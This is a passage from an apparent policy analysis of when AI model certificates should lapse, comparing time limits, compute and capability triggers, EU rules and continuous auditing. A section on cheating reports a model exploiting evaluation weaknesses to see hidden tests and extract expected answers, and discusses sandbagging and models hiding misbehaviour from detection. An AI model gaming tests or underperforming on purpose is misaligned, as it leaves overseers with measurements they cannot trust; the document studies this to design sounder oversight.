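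The algorithmic rate is the less reliable of the two inputs. A data centre can count its operations, but researchers have to infer algorithmic progress from how much less compute a newer model needs to match an older one, and the estimate varies with the benchmark they choose. New techniques can also bring sudden gains, which a steady yearly rate averages out.

These rates describe the industry as a whole, but a single developer's compute tends to rise in steps. Until GPT-5, each numbered GPT model used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before. A jump that large passes a fourfold trigger three times in one generation, and the trigger may not be reached again until the next big training run. The formula is useful for comparing a compute multiple with a calendar period, but a certifier could not use it to predict when a particular company's certificate would lapse.

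A period of t years can also be converted into a compute trigger, because effective compute grows by a factor of g^t in that time. At 15-fold annual growth, effective compute would increase by a factor of about 2 to 3.9 in the three to six months between Anthropic's Risk Reports. The lowest-cost period in the earlier example, 4.9 months, corresponds to a threefold trigger. A three-year certificate would span a 3,375-fold increase. No company seems to have proposed waiting that long between tests of its frontier models, although a three-year certificate on a fixed model differs from a three-year gap in testing new ones.

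### The one-third test for modified models

EU guidance uses a relative amount of compute for a narrower purpose, to decide when a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes a provider with legal duties of its own. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this happens when the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute. The Commission expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional cases.

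Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that if the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, a fixed amount replaces it. That amount is a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models.

Suppose the original model took 6 × 10^25 operations to train. A modifier who knows this becomes a provider by using more than a third of that, 2 × 10^25, while one who can't find out becomes a provider above 3.3 × 10^24, a sixth as much. Even a very large modification can stay under the one-third limit. A company could use 1.5 × 10^25 operations to modify this model and remain below it, but if the company had used the same compute to train a model from scratch, the Act would presume that model to pose systemic risk.

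A new provider's duties normally cover only its own modification, such as documenting the extra compute and data. But a provider that modifies a model with systemic risk must meet all the systemic-risk obligations and notify the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

The one-third test does not apply to the original developer, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) stresses. The developer's later training stays within the same model's lifecycle, no matter how much compute it takes, so a certificate that adopted the test would not account for changes by the company most able to make them.

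The one-third threshold is also a poor guide to how much a modification matters. Epoch AI estimates that the reinforcement-learning techniques used after pre-training to produce "reasoning models" can raise a model's performance to that of one with about ten times the pre-training. In its illustrative figures, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of this reinforcement learning matches one with $200 million of pre-training. That adds only a tenth of the original compute, well below the threshold, but an assessor who had certified the model beforehand would probably want to reassess it.

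### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

One advantage of compute as a trigger is that developers know roughly how much a training run will need before it starts, because they have to reserve the chips. The annex to the European Commission's (2025) guidelines gives two ways to estimate it. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the running time and the share of capacity in use. The other method uses the model's architecture. A common rule of thumb for today's language models is six operations per parameter per token of training text, so a model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10^25 operations. Another advantage is that two engineers with the same records should get similar answers, which is rarely true of two people judging whether a model is "significantly more capable".

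A model can improve a great deal without using more compute. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 probably used less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, although the exact figures are uncertain. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 operations of pre-training if it had followed the earlier pattern. Yet GPT-5 did better on many useful tasks, including coding and search, and went to the top of Epoch's capability index. Under a rule based on raw compute, a certificate from the GPT-4.5 period would have stayed valid because GPT-5 would have counted as a smaller, less important release.

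Epoch AI attributes the change to reinforcement learning. Before September 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on the later stages. With the new techniques, tripling compute on the later stages was at least as useful as tripling it on pre-training. If pre-training takes 100 units and the later stages take one, tripling the later stages raises the total from 101 to 103. A trigger based on total compute would count this as a 2% increase, even though the gain is comparable to tripling pre-training.

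OpenAI could have applied the techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks it chose a smaller one because experiments on large models take longer and it faced pressure from rivals. Epoch AI expected this phase to be temporary. Compute for reinforcement learning was growing perhaps tenfold every four months and would soon make up a large share of the total, so Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, but there appears to be no public estimate of training compute for it or for the other leading closed models of 2026. Outsiders therefore can't check the prediction, and an auditor would need the developer's own records to check a compute-based certificate.

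Effective compute should in theory catch what raw compute misses. In Epoch AI's illustration, the newer recipe costs about $22 million instead of $202 million for the same performance, so algorithmic efficiency has risen about ninefold. But calculating that figure requires training or testing models and comparing their performance. This already measures capability directly, so effective compute adds little except a unit that is easier to dispute. This is probably the strongest objection to using effective compute as a certificate trigger, because compute was attractive as a number that everyone could know in advance.

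Even raw compute is hard to define. A developer can use a large model to write training data for a small one, a form of distillation. Epoch AI asks whether the small model's total should then include the compute that trained the large one. Leaving it out makes a capable small model appear to have needed little compute, while including it gives every small model trained this way a total as large as a frontier model's. Experiments also complicate the count. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a March 2026 analysis which found that final training runs account for a minority of companies' research compute spending. By Epoch AI's rough figures, OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, while its final training run probably shrank.

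Training compute also doesn't measure capability gained after training, such as from letting a model reason for longer or giving it better tools. OpenAI treats a single round of capability tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, partly because of these later gains.

### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that compute is an inexpensive first filter, not a measure of risk. It picks out the few models that deserve expensive tests and leaves thousands of small ones alone. The EU uses it roughly this way. The 10^25 line creates a presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model below it based on other factors, such as the size of its dataset or the kinds of input it handles. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* follows the same order, using legal thresholds to determine which models it covers and tests to assess how dangerous they are.

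Computing power is a good filter for deciding whom to regulate. Sacks's complaint is then mostly about where to set the threshold, and a low one makes some developers run a test they didn't need. The filter works less well for deciding when to reassess, because there it mostly errs in the more dangerous way, by missing models that need reassessment. It would have missed GPT-5 and almost any improvement that relied on a small amount of additional reinforcement learning.

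A certificate could still use raw compute to require a new assessment, but not to rule one out. Any run with at least four times the compute of the certified model would require a new assessment, while the decision for smaller runs would depend on other triggers. The main benefit would be advance notice. Large pre-training runs and moderately thorough audits both take months, so a developer that reported a run when it began would give the assessor time to assemble a team before the model was finished.

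## Certificates tied to a change in capability

A compute trigger assumes that more computing power has produced a more capable model. A scheme could instead test the model and keep the certificate valid until a measured capability passes a stated level or rises by a stated amount from when the certificate was issued. GPT-5 would have triggered this rule, even though it probably used less compute than GPT-4.5. Updates that did not change the model's abilities would leave the certificate in force.

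No certification scheme seems to tie its certificates to changes in capability. The closest equivalent is the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, whose safety chapter was written by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues. According to the European Commission, the chapter is relevant only to the few providers whose models pose systemic risk under the AI Act. Signatories to the chapter report to the EU's AI Office and receive no certificate, but they have to settle most of the questions a certifier would face.

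### What the rule has to specify

The scheme first needs a measure of capability. The Code asks companies to define risk tiers in terms of model capabilities. Each tier must be measurable, and at least one must be above any the model has reached. A certificate could use that unreached tier as its limit. The capability measured has to match the harm, because a test of hacking skill reveals little about whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. A certificate covering both dangers would need two limits.

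The margin can be a fixed level or a relative rise. A fixed level suits a claim about danger, such as a claim that the model can't break into a company network unaided. A relative rise suits a claim about evidence, since findings about a model that handles one-hour tasks may not hold for one that handles eight-hour tasks. In either case, the limit should be well below the point where harm becomes likely. The Code's safety margin has to allow for capability gains after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out everything the model can do, and safeguards that people get around.

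Who measures a model matters because its developer has a reason to want a low score and can easily get one by giving the model poor tools or too little time. The Code requires qualified outside evaluators as well as the company's own, unless the company looked early and could not appoint any, or the model closely resembles one already assessed. Outside evaluators may still depend on the developer. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR reports that it changed no conclusions because of this review, but it warns the public not to rely on the work as formal oversight.

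Checks also have to be frequent enough for the margin. If a capability doubles every four months and the assessor tests every six, it can grow 2.8-fold between tests. To act before a fourfold rise, a scheme would therefore have to set its limit at about 1.4 times the certified level. Testing each new version before release avoids most of this problem, and the Code requires a company that plans a change that would undermine its safety case to finish its reassessment before putting the changed model on the market. Companies must also run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, which may depend on time, compute or user access. They must normally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

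When a model reaches the limit, the scheme can end the certificate, suspend it or require a new assessment. If a model's risks are no longer acceptable, the Code requires the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again. A certifier has less power, since it can withdraw its certificate but not the product.

### Three measures and their rates

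METR's time horizon expresses a model's ability as the length of task it can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, evaluators run a model several times on each of more than 200 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fit a curve to the results. The curve can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

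Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which can be much shorter than h. With h at 12 hours and an illustrative β of 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours, so a certificate would have to name the success rate as well as the horizon.

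*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), applies the 80% horizon to hacking. It uses self-contained tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a system, and allows at most 2.5 million tokens per task. Under that limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

Epoch AI reports that its Capabilities Index, which covers a broader range of skills, has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without the newer reasoning techniques. The table extends each rate over the four years of an Annex III certificate.

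| Measure | Period | Rate | Change over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, 50% horizon | 2019 onwards | Doubles every 196 days | About 170-fold |
| METR, 50% horizon | 2023 onwards | Doubles every 131 days | About 2,300-fold |
| METR, 50% horizon | 2024 onwards | Doubles every 89 days | About 90,000-fold |
| AISI, 80% cyber horizon | Late 2024 to February 2026 | Doubles every 4.7 months | About 1,200-fold |
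| Epoch AI, capabilities index | September 2024 onwards | Rises 14 points a year | 56 points |

The METR rates come from METR (2026), a January update to its method. The 89-day figure is probably a little too short, because in March METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons more than earlier models'. AISI's estimate fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, and may still be too long, because two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, came out well above the trend. AISI doesn't yet know whether they mark a faster trend or a one-off jump.

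Four months is a reasonable round figure for the doubling time of METR's 80% horizon, which AISI calculates at 4.0 to 4.2 months. At that rate, a four-year certificate would span twelve doublings, a factor of 4,096. A one-hour horizon would grow to 4,096 hours, about two years of full-time work. This calculation is not a forecast. No one has tasks long enough to test such a figure, and the table's range of 170 to 90,000 comes only from choosing different starting years.

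The calculation is more useful in reverse, to find how long a certificate would last for a given rise in capability. With a doubling time of four months, a certificate that allowed a twofold rise in METR's horizon would last four months, and one that allowed an eightfold rise would last a year. A certificate that allowed a five-point rise on Epoch's index would last a little over four months. The two measures seem to agree, since five points roughly equalled one doubling of METR's horizon when the index launched. But the agreement is partly circular because Epoch AI includes METR's horizons in the index.

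All these rates describe the best models available at each date, so they apply to a product whose maker keeps moving to the newest frontier model, or to a certificate for the developer's whole range of models. A product that stays on one model does not improve as the industry does. If its certificate were tied to its own capability, the certificate could last until the provider retired the model.

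### How a fixed model becomes more dangerous

A model can do more a year after its assessment even if its weights have not changed. Users may learn to write better prompts, and they can connect the model to new tools, let it work for longer, or improve the scaffold, which is the software that runs the model in a loop and passes it the results of each action.

AISI's tests show how much the token budget can matter. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time, and without the cap it solved all six every time. AISI keeps the cap so that it can compare models over the years, because without it the success rates are too high to calculate a horizon. In a separate simulated attack on a company network, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times as many, and thinks that performance would probably have kept improving beyond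 that. Recent models gained the most from larger budgets. A certificate based on the capped score would therefore understate what a well-funded user could do with the same model.

Changing the scaffold made less difference in METR's comparison of its old testing software, Vivaria, with a newer one, Inspect. On the original task set, o3's horizon was 94 minutes under Vivaria and 78 under Inspect, while GPT-4o's was 9.2 and 6.0. METR found that both models did significantly better under Vivaria, but the other three models it compared did not. On the enlarged task set, the gap for o3 almost vanished. METR developed Vivaria and AISI developed Inspect to run evaluations, so the comparison can't show how much a determined user could improve a model's performance over several months.

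Anyone who can fine-tune the model can change it more deeply by altering the weights of a copy, while the provider keeps serving the certified original. The Code expects evaluators to match the skill of the people who might misuse the model, including by fine-tuning it, and to test the version with the fewest safeguards. If a scheme based its capability limit on the default product instead, some users' versions would already exceed that limit when the certificate was issued.

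Developers also improve models without changing their names. After its first round of tests on Claude Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer checkpoint (a saved state of a model from its training). The newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. If the certificate named only "Claude Mythos Preview", this gain would have gone unnoticed without another test.

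Risk can also rise while capability stays level. Suppose a developer offers a model only to vetted security teams and then opens it to the public. Its cyber horizon does not change, but people who want to attack hospitals can now use it. The Code lists the number, skill and motivation of malicious users as sources of risk, and lets companies use changes in user access as trigger points. A certificate tied only to a capability score would stay valid, so the scheme would have to name the permitted users or add a separate trigger for wider access.

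### Scores near the limit

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In January 2026, its suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Human experts had completed timed attempts at just five of them, and the lengths of the rest are estimates. AISI's tests reach their limit sooner, since the longest task is 12 hours and Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even under the token cap. A limit of 40 hours would be impossible to enforce today, because METR could not tell a model at 30 hours from one at 60.

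Noise is a problem even well below the ceiling. METR's January estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a 95% interval of 170 to 729. Suppose a certificate on that model allowed the estimate to double, to 640 minutes. Under a cautious rule based on the upper bound, the certificate would end on the day of issue, because 729 is already above the limit. Under a lenient rule, it could last until the lower bound passed 640. With an interval of the same proportions, the estimate would have to reach about 1,200 minutes first. At four months per doubling, that would take more than seven months, instead of the four it would take the estimate to reach 640.

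A small margin would mostly detect noise. METR's errors are somewhat smaller when it compares two models, because the models tend to do well or badly on the same tasks, but METR (2026) still sees little point in caring whether a model is 10% or 20% better than the previous best. On Epoch's index, the 90% interval for Gemini 2.5 Pro is almost five points wide, about as wide as the margin in the example above.

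A model's score can also change because the test changed. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes when METR changed its tasks and testing software in January, so a certificate with a 50% margin would have lapsed even though the model was the same. The following March, METR calculated a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6 on the full task suite but 7 hours 11 minutes on the private tasks alone, so the model would have exceeded a ten-hour limit only on the full suite. Most of the gap came from a few public tasks on which the model did especially well, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them.

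In the same analysis, METR altered Opus 4.6's data to give it a perfect record on tasks under 15 minutes, and its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, so removing them made it steeper. A developer could therefore improve a model on easy tasks, without making it worse on others, and move its measured horizon further below the limit.

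When the test suite changes, a certification scheme can still compare the certified model with its successor by measuring both on the same version. That requires continued access to the older model. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models from its earlier suite, partly because some of the others were no longer publicly available. Because providers retire models quickly, a certifier would need the developer to keep the certified version available for testing after customers lose access.

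### Cheating and test recognition

The widest disagreement in METR's results came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which exploited weaknesses in the tests more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same scaffold. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests used to grade its work. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR scored the results in three ways.

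| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to about a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling. A certificate with a 16-hour limit would have remained valid under the standard scoring but expired under both alternatives.

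Counting cheating attempts as failures is sensible for a score meant to show how well a model does honest work. It is less cautious for a limit meant to catch dangerous capability, because finding and exploiting a flaw in a test environment is itself a hacking skill. METR adds that the wording of instructions can change how often a model cheats, so a certificate would also need to specify the prompts used in testing.

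A model that recognises a test could distort the score in the other direction by deliberately performing below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment, but did not report that the model had held back on purpose. Sandbagging would still matter more under a capability limit, because a model that underperformed when tested would keep its certificate. The Code requires companies to use methods that reduce this risk, such as fine-tuning a model so that it shows its full ability, but even then a low score is weaker evidence than a high one.

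METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because OpenAI had detected and shared incidents and would probably have noticed worse tendencies too. METR would worry more if later models showed much less misbehavior, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Determining whether such a model had improved or was hiding its misbehavior requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which a short test before release does not provide.

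### When nobody can measure the model

Defenders of capability triggers can reply that a failed measurement should end or suspend the certificate. The certificate is a claim that a model is below the limit, and once the test can't determine whether it is, nobody has current evidence for that claim. That uncertainty should count against whoever wants others to rely on the certificate. The Code partly follows this approach by requiring a company to update its report when developments undermine the validity of earlier tests, or when better test methods cast material doubt on its risk assessment.

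The rule would be harsh on developers. A ceiling affects every strong model at once, so many products could lose their certificates in the same week even if none had become riskier. Evaluators also have limited capacity, so a company could end up uncertified because of their backlog. METR needs at least one to two weeks per model, doesn't promise to cover every release, and listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a published horizon.

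Some of this harshness is useful because it would give developers a reason to pay for harder tests before they need them. Suspension seems fairer than withdrawal, since a developer could restore the certificate by taking a better test instead of starting over. A short extension is reasonable when an evaluator's backlog delays the test, but waiting doesn't help if no existing test is hard enough.

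A scheme can avoid much of the trouble by setting limits within the range its tests can measure. A result of "at least 16 hours" is vague, but it is enough to end a certificate with a ten-hour limit. The developer of the more capable model would then need a different kind of certificate, based on safeguards instead of the model's inability to do harm.

METR had no usable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. It judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research. That is a reasonable expert opinion, but a certificate that depended on it would lack the main advantage of a numerical limit, which is that both sides can see in advance when the certificate will end.

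### Comparison with a model already assessed

Assessors can also avoid a full measurement by comparing the new model with one they have already accepted. The Code calls the result a "similarly safe or safer" model. The comparison applies to one risk at a time, and the new model must meet three conditions:

1. The company foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm.
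2. Its scores on relevant light-weight benchmarks are no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
3. The company knows of no difference in design, tools, tendencies or safeguards that would materially increase the risk, and has no other reason to expect an increase.

A model that passes for a given risk doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk. If it passes for every risk the company has identified, it is also exempt from the six-monthly report update. This would suit certification well, since a model could keep its certificate after a small update without another months-long audit.

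METR made a similar inference, outside the Code, about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It had already concluded that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research or from models copying themselves without permission. It judged the new model to be a low-risk improvement, with no critical changes to its tools, design or training incentives. METR still measured the model's time horizon, which was 2 hours 42 minutes, compared with about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. The 18% rise is well within the error bars, but it would meet the Code's second condition only if it counted as a minor gain.

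The inference fails when the benchmarks are too easy. Mythos Preview scored 100% on AISI's longest tasks, and a much stronger successor would score 100% too, so the two would look equally safe on that evidence. The comparison would also miss capabilities hidden by sandbagging or added by tools that users connect afterwards.

The reference model may also be a weak standard. A model can qualify if it was on the market before the Code's safety chapter was published in July 2025, and if the company knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. A model from spring 2025 could therefore serve as the reference without having gone through the Code's full assessment.

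Small increases in capability can add up, as small version changes do. If each model is 10% more capable than its reference and then becomes the reference for the next, capability more than doubles in eight steps. The Code requires a reference model released after the chapter's publication to have completed the full assessment, but it doesn't expressly say whether a model that skipped outside evaluation under the exemption counts. A certification scheme could settle this by comparing every update with the last model that outsiders examined, much as Common Criteria compares each change with the certified version.

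If researchers find that the reference is more dangerous than its assessors thought, that undermines the assessment of every model that relied on it. The Code gives the company six months to find another suitable reference or complete the steps it skipped. The typical model in the earlier table stays available for 16 months, so customers could spend more than a third of a model's life relying on a comparison that no longer holds.

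## Combining time limits with event triggers

A fixed date stays the same whatever happens to a product, and an event trigger works only if somebody notices the event. Combining them can address both problems by making a review due on a set date or at a set event, whichever comes first. The EU's Code of Practice already works roughly this way for general-purpose models, though it issues no certificates. Other designs would let a certificate change status automatically. Applying each rule separately to one product first makes it easier to see what combining them adds.

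### Four rules applied to OpenAI's releases

Suppose an assessor had certified a product on 7 August 2025, the day OpenAI released GPT-5, and the product's maker then switched to each new OpenAI model as it came out. The last switch, to GPT-6 Astra, would have come on 3 September 2026, 392 days later.

| Rule | Reviews due by 3 September 2026 | When |
|---|---|---|
| Four-year date | 0 | First due in August 2029 |
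| Twelve-month date | 1 | 7 August 2026 |
| New version | At least 8 | Six release dates in Epoch AI's table of record-setting models, plus GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Multiple of training compute | Unknown | No public estimates for the recent models |
| Five-point rise on Epoch's index | 2 or 3 | 5 February, 23 April and perhaps 3 September 2026 |

The twelve-month review would have fallen due 27 days before Astra arrived. The assessor would have spent August reviewing a model that was about to be replaced, and the next review would not be due until August 2027.

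The version rule would have required a review every 49 days on average. Two of the reviews would have been for GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.1, whose index scores were within half a point of GPT-5's. If each review took three months, the assessor would have had 24 months of work to do in 13 months.

The capability rule triggers a review when the product's model scores five points more than it did at the last review. That gives intervals of 182, 77 and 133 days. The first two are fairly safe, but the third depends on which edition of Epoch's scores the certifier uses, because a re-estimate of less than one point determines whether Astra was five points ahead of the April model. The rule could therefore miss the move to GPT-6, so it needs a backstop.

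A time limit can fill that gap. Under a rule of "five points or six months", the February review would have come two days before the deadline, so the time limit would have made no difference. If Astra then fell just short of five points, the next review would still be due on 23 October 2026, 50 days after Astra's release. With a twelve-month limit, the wait would be 232 days.

This evidence covers one developer over 13 months, and Epoch's index measures general ability, not danger. Epoch also can't score a model until benchmark results are available, so a certifier who relied on the public index would always start its review after the release.

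### The Code's calendar and its exceptions

The Code has separate timetables for a company's safety framework, which explains how the company judges and limits risk, and for its report on each model. Samwald and colleagues wrote most of the deadlines as "whichever is sooner" rules or gave them exceptions.

| What falls due | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Assessment of the framework | Every 12 months from the model's release, or sooner on reasonable grounds |
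| Updated report on the company's most capable models | Every six months, with three exceptions |
| Updated report after a deliberate change to a model | Before the changed model goes on the market |
| Updated report on other grounds | Within "a reasonable amount of time" |
| Sending a finished update to the EU's AI Office | Five business days |
| First report of a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

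The framework assessment covers whether the company has followed its framework and whether the framework suits the models it expects to develop and sell over the next 12 months. Reasonable grounds for an early assessment include a material change in how the company develops models, safeguards that are becoming less effective, and a serious incident or near miss. The incident may involve a "similar" model, so an incident with a competitor's model can also justify an early assessment.

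Between full assessments, the company runs lighter tests at trigger points that it chooses and has to justify. For example, the hypothetical developer in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) tests at each doubling of effective compute, after each phase of post-training, before new teams get access, and before the model gets new tools. At the fastest growth rates considered earlier, a doubling takes two to three months. METR does not present the draft as a recommendation or claim that it reduces risk to an acceptable level.

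If the lighter tests, monitoring after release or incident reports raise concerns, the company has to investigate further or repeat the full assessment. It can reuse any parts of the old assessment that still apply.

Measure 7.6 covers the report on each model. The company must update it when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for calling the risks acceptable has been "materially undermined". The Code's examples are:

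- one of the conditions that the report itself had to list has come true;
- the model's abilities, tendencies or tools have changed materially, for example through more post-training or more computing power per answer;
- people are using the model, or building it into products, in materially different ways;
- a serious incident or near miss has occurred;
- new evidence or better test methods suggest that the assessment was materially inaccurate.

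The six-monthly update has three exceptions. One, for models judged similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model, came up in the previous section. Another applies if the model's capabilities, tendencies and tools have not changed since the last report. This sensibly avoids duplicate work, but a company that hasn't noticed a change will believe that it qualifies. That weakens the main argument for scheduled reviews, which is that they can find changes nobody reported.

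The remaining exception applies if the company will release a more capable model in less than a month. Measure 7.6 doesn't specify what happens if that release is delayed. The six-month rule also covers only the company's most capable models, so a model can stop being subject to it once the company has released a better one, even if most customers still use the older model. The company would still have to update its report if one of the listed grounds arose.

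Measure 7.7 lets a company submit a report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim report and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. This three-week delay is small for a six-monthly report, but it is more than a quarter of the shortest interval that the five-point rule gives in the OpenAI record.

### Certificates that downgrade themselves

The Code has no certificate to suspend. Brundage and colleagues, who would review each part of a company on a schedule based on how fast it changes, propose "live certification". Each certificate would state the conditions it rests on, such as the model version, the safety configuration and how customers access the model, and define which changes are material. After a material change, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until someone had reviewed it.

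Information security and aviation offer precedents. Organisations with information security certificates have to keep their controls working and correct weaknesses as conditions change. An aviation company has to apply for an amended approval if its activities change so that it no longer meets the requirements. AI systems change more often than either, and sometimes so gradually that the change has no clear date.

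Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, applies the aviation comparison to the documents that govern AI systems, such as system prompts, policies and instruction files for coding agents. He starts from DO-330, a standard for qualifying the software tools that engineers use in certifying aircraft software. It distinguishes these cases:

1. If the tool, its requirements and its environment are all the same, the old qualification stands.
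2. If only the environment has changed, the qualification stands if the applicant shows that the new environment is equivalent.
3. If the tool has changed, it needs requalification, limited to the parts that an impact analysis identifies.

A change, large or small, matters only if it affects how the tool's outputs support the certification. The applicant must also show that a qualification still holds, or it lapses. Zietsman points out that in most AI governance, people instead assume a document is valid until something goes wrong.

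He proposes that each governing document name the events that end its validity, a maximum period, and the person who has to start the review. As a direction for research, he also suggests making validity depend on whether certain assumptions hold. His example is ACAS Xu, a drone collision-avoidance system whose safety case assumes accurate sensors and cooperative aircraft nearby. If those assumptions fail, the safety case fails too, even if nobody has changed the software. An AI certificate could similarly depend on the assumption that only vetted users have access, or that no public jailbreak gets past the filter.

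None of the 34 governance documents Zietsman examined contained an expiry condition. He designed the scoring instrument himself and used AI models as raters, and he acknowledges that finding a gap with his own instrument doesn't validate it. The finding is still fairly believable, since it takes little judgment to see whether a document contains an expiry date. It matters less for certificates, which do carry dates but usually lack a list of trigger events.

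### ETSI's "living certificate"

The most detailed procedure comes from ETSI, one of the EU's three official standards organisations. Announcing it in January 2026, ETSI (2026) argued that audits at a single point in time are no longer sufficient for AI systems that keep changing. ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026) works as follows:

1. The provider, normally the company being assessed, lists the laws, standards and customer demands that apply to the system.
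2. It translates them into metrics with thresholds that a computer can check, and sets up the measurements. Stakeholders review and approve this specification.
3. Software collects evidence, such as logs, test results and data samples, and compares it with the thresholds.
4. The software produces a report with an updated conformity status, and later cycles check whether corrections worked.

Scheduled reviews, system updates and unplanned events such as data drift, falling performance or a security anomaly all start a new cycle. Stakeholders approve the method once, and again only if the system, its data or the requirements change significantly. A company that replaced its model every 49 days would need a new approval each time if each replacement counted as a significant change.

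A certification body can connect its own systems to the provider's evidence and update, renew or revoke the certificate automatically. ETSI calls this a "living certificate". The provider is liable for the integrity of the evidence and for supplying it continuously, and the certification body is liable for applying the agreed decision rules correctly and impartially.

ETSI offers the method as a way to meet the AI Act's aims and acknowledges that the Act doesn't require it. The method assumes that people can turn any relevant standard into measurable tests for any type of AI system. That is reasonable for the examples in ETSI's annex, which check a customer-support assistant for leaks of personal data and a demand-forecasting system for data drift. The assumption is much stronger for a general assistant, because no one can list all its tasks in advance.

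The published trial was also narrow, as Knoblauch and Shrestha (2025) tried the method on a system that answers questions about medical images. A later book chapter, *Automating Lifecycle Compliance* (2026), extends the framework to the duties of general-purpose model providers, including monitoring capabilities. That monitoring would face the measurement problems described in the previous section, such as models reaching the maximum score on a test, and automation does not solve them.

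### What the NIST proof establishes

Supporters of continuous assessment can now cite a mathematical argument that no finite set of guardrails (the filters and rules that decide which requests an AI system refuses) can resist every adversarial prompt. NIST announced the proof, by Apostol Vassilev, one of its senior scientists, in June 2026 under a headline presenting it as support for a "continuous-monitor-and-update" security model.

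Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Suppose a policy blocks an infinite set of prompts, which is easy to arrange because anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer by adding harmless text. The argument then runs like this:

1. Choose a number n. There are only finitely many computer programs of length n or less, and each prints at most one prompt. So for infinitely many blocked prompts, it is true that no program that short can print them.
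2. Suppose a checker could prove this for some particular prompt. Then a program could search through every prompt and every possible proof, and print the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof.
3. That search program has a fixed length, plus about log₂ n bits to store n. For large n, it is much shorter than n.
4. A short program has now printed a prompt that no short program can print, which is a contradiction. The checker can therefore never prove the statement, although it is true for infinitely many prompts.

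The statement the checker can't prove is about program length. Vassilev concludes from it that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but a filter can block a prompt without knowing the shortest program that prints it. A filter that refused everything would be useless, but it would let no attack through. The step from the theorem to real jailbreaks therefore seems to need a further argument that the paper doesn't supply. The conclusion is still very plausible for filters that have to let ordinary requests through, mainly because attackers keep succeeding.

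Even if Vassilev's conclusion is correct, it shows only that a successful prompt exists. It gives no estimate of how long an attacker would need to find one, or of how quickly protection declines after an assessment, so it can't help anyone choose between a six-month and a twelve-month certificate. It also applies to a continuously updated system, because the set of rules in force on any given day is still finite. Vassilev writes only that updating the rules with newly discovered attacks "may be effective".

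NIST recommends constantly searching for new attacks, regularly updating the guardrails, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. This is meant to make attacks require more resources than attackers have, though NIST acknowledges that it won't completely solve the problem. A certificate that followed this advice could state how much effort the assessors had spent on attacks by a given date and how quickly the provider had fixed the weaknesses they found, but it would not claim that the product is secure against jailbreaks.

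### Who declares a change, and what happens meanwhile

| Design | Who declares a change | Who decides whether it is material | Status in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
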